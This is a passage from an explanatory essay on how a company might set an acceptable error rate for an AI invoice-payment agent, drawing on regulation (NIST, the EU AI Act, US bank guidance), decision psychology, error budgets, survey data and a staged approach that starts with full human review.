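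The growth in lawsuits is also weaker evidence than it looks. American Banker quotes a 978% rise in US cases related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025, but ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so the count started very low. The percentage doesn't show how likely any one company is to be sued.

### What laws and standards require

The main official texts leave the number to the organisation, and three of the four in this table changed in 2026 or are under revision:

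| Text | What it says about the number | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Organisations define their own tolerance | Voluntary; NIST is revising the 2023 version |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers set test thresholds in advance and declare accuracy | Start postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US guidance on bank models | Banks set their own performance thresholds | Replaced in April 2026; excludes AI agents |
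| US framework for bank examiners | Banks need no separate risk appetite for AI | New in November 2026; sets no requirements for banks |

In its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), NIST tells organisations to define a reasonable risk tolerance where no guidelines exist, and then use the framework to manage the risk. The framework therefore applies after the step the invoice company finds difficult, which is setting the tolerance. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where people can't resolve how to specify a tolerance. In April 2026, NIST also released a concept note for a version aimed at critical infrastructure.

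The EU's AI Act comes closest to demanding a number in advance. *Article 9* (European Commission) requires developers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. *Article 15* (European Commission) requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and how the developer measured it. The Act doesn't specify how accurate a system must be, but it requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" (Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Act).

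A company also has to set its own tolerance for error, even when a developer declares how accurate its system is. If a developer declared that its system reads 97% of totals correctly, the company using it would still have to decide whether three errors in a hundred are too many.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The accuracy rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring of individuals, and on 2 August 2028 for products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. Paying supplier invoices is not an Annex III use, so the invoice company probably won't have to declare anything.

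In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the model risk guidance that US banks had worked under since 2011 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). In the new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the agencies expect banks to compare a model's output with real results and consider changes when errors exceed the bank's "established performance thresholds". The text gives no figures, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as too novel and fast-changing.

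Another of the agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises national banks. Its *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that examiners won't criticise a bank for departing from the guidance, and that the agencies planned to ask banks about their use of AI, including agents.

In November, the OCC addressed agents in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence, along with the technology's promise and potential.) The framework suggests that controls could tighten as the possible consequences of a failure grow. By its reasoning, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Banks may define a separate risk appetite for AI, but they don't have to. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues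 Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists defining one among the steps a bank's board can take, and notes that thresholds for monitoring and escalation may depend on a use's consequences and autonomy.

### One percent of ten thousand

An error percentage may seem acceptable until a business multiplies it by the number of cases. PYMNTS's *Billtrust CTO Says a 1% AI Error Rate Can Create 100 Problems* (2026) refers in its headline to 100 problems a day, which implies 10,000 transactions a day. Billtrust sells payment software and benefits from this concern, but the arithmetic is right. The invoice company pays 10,000 invoices a year, so a 1% error rate would mean 100 wrong payments a year, or about two a week.

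Stating the same risk as a percentage or as a frequency can lead to different decisions. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient from a mental hospital. Of the clinicians who were told that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing violence, 21% refused, compared with 41% of those who were told that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit violence. The researchers attribute the difference to the images of violent people that "20 of every 100" calls up and a percentage doesn't.

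Wrong invoices are less vivid than violent patients, so the effect on a finance manager may be smaller. Still, a committee that approved a tolerance of "1%" may reject it after seeing the first monthly list of eight wrong payments, each with a supplier's name on it. Showing the committee such a list before it decides takes little effort.

### Preferences that form during the question

Managers may not already have an answer when asked how much uncertainty they will accept. Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form a preference while they respond, so how the question is asked helps determine their answer.

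Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) described two road-safety programmes to participants. One would cost $55 million and result in 500 casualties a year, and the other would cost $12 million and result in 570. About two thirds of participants chose the safer programme, paying an extra $43 million to avoid 70 casualties, or about $614,000 each. Other participants saw the same table with one figure missing and had to fill in the amount that would make the programmes equally attractive. Nearly all of their answers implied a preference for the cheaper programme. People who have to choose tend to go by the more important attribute, here safety, while people who have to name a figure weigh cost and safety against each other.

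Reversals also occur with real money. In a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1973) offered gamblers pairs of bets such as these:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11/12, for 12 chips | 1/12, for 24 chips | 9 chips |
| B | 2/12, for 79 chips | 10/12, for 5 chips | 9 chips |

Gamblers chose bet A, which had the better chance of winning, about as often as bet B, which had the larger prize. But of those who chose A, 87% demanded a higher price to sell B. People focus on the chance of winning when they choose between bets and on the size of the prize when they price them.

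A manager at the invoice company may therefore give incompatible answers to "How many wrong payments can we accept?" and "Which of these two review plans do you want?" The experiments show this effect in individuals answering unfamiliar questions. It may be weaker in firms, which make some decisions repeatedly, see the results and have accountants who object to inconsistencies. But most firms have had little practice deciding how many errors to accept from an AI agent, because the question is new to them.

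### A new model under an old number

Even a well-chosen threshold can become unsuitable when the model changes. Suppose a company's directors let the agent pay any invoice with a score above 95%, because 99% of such payments were right in the test. If a new model gives higher scores to the same invoices, the error rate among paid invoices rises even though the rule hasn't changed. Even GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, two models from one family, differed widely in how readily they escalated.

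The directors can avoid this by approving the tolerance, such as 1% wrong payments, and leaving the engineers to recalculate the threshold for every new model. That requires a new test each time, and a firm that doesn't want to pay for one will be tempted to keep the old threshold. The tolerance can change too. NIST expects risk tolerances to shift as AI systems, policies and norms do.

### What companies do in practice

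Companies appear to limit what agents may do more often than they state an acceptable error rate. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and studied 20 deployments through interviews. They found that 68% of production agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Practitioners named reliability their biggest problem.

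A team can restrict the damage an agent can do by limiting it to ten steps, without estimating how often it fails. But the study didn't collect data on tolerances, so it can't show that teams used step limits as a substitute. Its respondents were builders whose agents had mostly reached users, and the survey is a year old.

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports survey results from the technology site VentureBeat. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at companies with autonomous agents said they already let some changes to live software go out on automated checks alone, or were building towards it within a year. In August, 56% said so. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

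About 118 of the August survey's 140 respondents worked at companies with autonomous agents. With a sample that small, chance alone could move the 56% by about nine points either way. The two surveys also reached different people, all readers or panel members who chose to take part. More of the August group had the final say on buying AI (53%, against 44% in July), but the share fell among these buyers too, from 88% to 61%.

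The two groups may have differed in ways that job titles don't reveal. Use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, and companies rarely adopt a tool that fast. The figures could reflect a real loss of confidence, but they aren't good evidence of its size, and they concern software changes rather than payments.

VentureBeat also found that 61% of respondents whose companies test agents before release had seen at least one AI feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers in the past twelve months. Because this figure counts companies rather than releases, a company with hundreds of releases could be in the 61% even if very few of them failed. Still, the finding helps explain why a manager might hesitate to let a test result replace an approval.

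Many firms have not yet settled who would decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. *When the machine should stop and call a human* (Bolling, 2026) cites a Deloitte report in which nearly three quarters of companies planned to deploy agents within two years, but only one in five had a mature way of governing them.

### Costs, budgets and past approvals

Instead of asking managers for an abstract percentage, a company can ask them for costs and calculate the threshold. An accountant can look up late fees and wages, and adding up the costs of all departments settles the dispute between accounts and purchasing. The answers still depend on how the question is worded, so it helps to ask it in two ways. If a manager puts the cost of an error at $300 and a review costs $6, the company should be willing to review 50 sound invoices to stop one error. If the manager finds 50 absurd but would accept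 20, that implies an error cost of $120 and a confidence threshold of 95%. The company can then discuss both answers with the manager. Asking for costs doesn't help with losses that nobody has seen yet, such as the first successful fraud.

Error budgets, which Google's engineers describe in *Site Reliability Engineering*, were designed to manage the conflict between releasing features quickly and keeping a service reliable. Managers set a target, such as answering 99.999% of requests in a quarter, and the remaining 0.001% is the budget. A fault that makes 0.0002% of the quarter's requests fail uses up a fifth of it. Developers may release new features while some budget is left, but must stop and work on reliability when it runs out. Both sides therefore have a reason not to waste the budget, and nobody has to treat every failure as unacceptable.

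This kind of budget is harder to apply to payments because errors are harder to count. Google's software can count every failed request, but the invoice company learns about most wrong payments only from its audit. Suppose the agent handles 1,700 invoices a quarter on its own and gets 1% wrong, or 17, and the clerk audits 150 of the 1,700. The audit will find no errors about 20% of the time, and about 20% of the time it will find three or more, which suggests at least 34 errors in total. The budget could therefore seem untouched or exceeded by chance, so the company would need a longer period or a larger audit. A single $6,000 loss would also use up years of a budget meant for $30 fees, so large losses need a separate rule.

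The budget still requires a target, which the company might infer from its past behaviour. Suppose it has always paid invoices under $200 without review, and a wrong one loses the full amount. If a review costs $6, skipping it makes sense only when fewer than 3% of those invoices are wrong. This calculation can reveal a tolerance that nobody has stated, and managers may decide they don't like it. But people also approve things out of haste or habit. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve nearly all of its requests, which doesn't show that they are content with the risk. It is therefore better to ask managers whether they accept an inferred tolerance than to use it directly as a setting.

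### Starting with full review

The reply that asks least of managers at the start is to review everything, then relax the review for one type of action at a time. Applied to the invoice agent, it would work like this:

1. The clerk enters the values for every invoice before seeing the agent's. A second clerk settles the differences, so the company also learns the first clerk's error rate.
2. Software sorts the results by type of payment and records what each of the agent's errors would have cost.
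3. After 500 invoices of one type, a manager sees what the reviews cost and what they prevented, and decides whether they should continue.
4. If they stop, the clerk still checks a random sample and any invoice whose score is below the threshold for its type.

At 10,000 invoices a year, full review by one clerk costs about $5,000 a month. Suppose the agent makes two errors in 500 invoices of each type, and the clerk's review, at $6, catches them:

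| Type of payment | Cost of an error | Error rate at which review pays | Result of 500 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled, account in the register | $30 | 20% | $3,000 spent to prevent $60 |
| Instant, account in the register | $300 | 2% | $3,000 spent to prevent $600 |
| New or changed account | $6,000 | 0.1% | $3,000 spent to prevent $12,000 |

Two errors in 500 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.3%. Even at that rate, unreviewed errors would cost an average of $0.39 per scheduled payment and $3.90 per instant one, less than the $6 review. The manager can stop routine review of both without naming an exact tolerance, because any plausible figure leads to the same decision. Payments to new accounts stay under review. Even 500 of those without an error would not justify stopping, since they would rule out only an error rate above about 0.6%, and the company makes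 just 200 such payments a year.

This approach avoids several of the earlier difficulties. The clerk's error rate comes from the same work as the agent's, and the manager chooses between two concrete policies and can see how much money is at stake. The approach also fits the OCC's framework. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the degree of human involvement may depend on consequences, autonomy, reversibility and volume. In VentureBeat's August survey, 32% of respondents at companies with autonomous agents already exempted specific low-risk agents or changes from review, though Plumb doesn't report how they chose them.

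Its weakness is that it depends on the quality of the first reviews. A clerk who checks 40 invoices a day may start to miss errors, which will make the agent look better than it is, so the company should plant known errors from the beginning. A new model restarts the count for every type. Fraudsters who learn that changed accounts always get a review may instead try to get a false number into the supplier register, where it will pass as verified. A company that has moved its clerk to other work will find it hard to bring review back, so it should decide in advance which audit result would trigger its return.

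### The case for not fixing a number early

A firm that declines to set an acceptable error rate before using an agent may be acting sensibly. It has no data on the agent, little on its clerks' errors and only a rough idea of the costs, so any figure would be a guess. That guess could do harm, because later discussions would start from it and staff would work towards it. A team with a 1% target can meet it by escalating every difficult invoice, or by deciding that a payment two days late isn't an error. Waiting carries little risk as long as a person reviews each payment, and each review provides data for setting a better target.

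US regulators have made a similar choice. According to Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, they have signalled that AI is advancing too quickly for definitive guidance to be practical. The OCC calls its framework a living document.

Some safety law sets no fixed number for acceptable risk. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes reading the Act's "acceptable" remaining risk in light of the established principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. In British safety law, this means a company must keep reducing a risk until the next step would cost grossly more than it is worth. For the invoice agent, the question would be whether another check is worth its price. The $0.50 search of the contract folder, which saved $4.30 per doubtful invoice, would be required whether the agent's error rate was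 3% or 0.3%.

These arguments hold while somebody reviews the agent's work. Once the agent pays invoices without review, the company has accepted some error rate, whether or not it has written one down, and a threshold left to the model could be anywhere from 53% to above 100%. Stanley, too, argues that banks must still face the risks despite the lack of guidance. The company also can't wait until it has seen the final test results, because it could then call whatever the agent achieved acceptable. The AI Act guards against this by requiring thresholds to be set before testing. A company can reasonably put off choosing an acceptable error rate while every payment is reviewed, but it should set one for each type of payment before the test that decides whether review of that type can stop.
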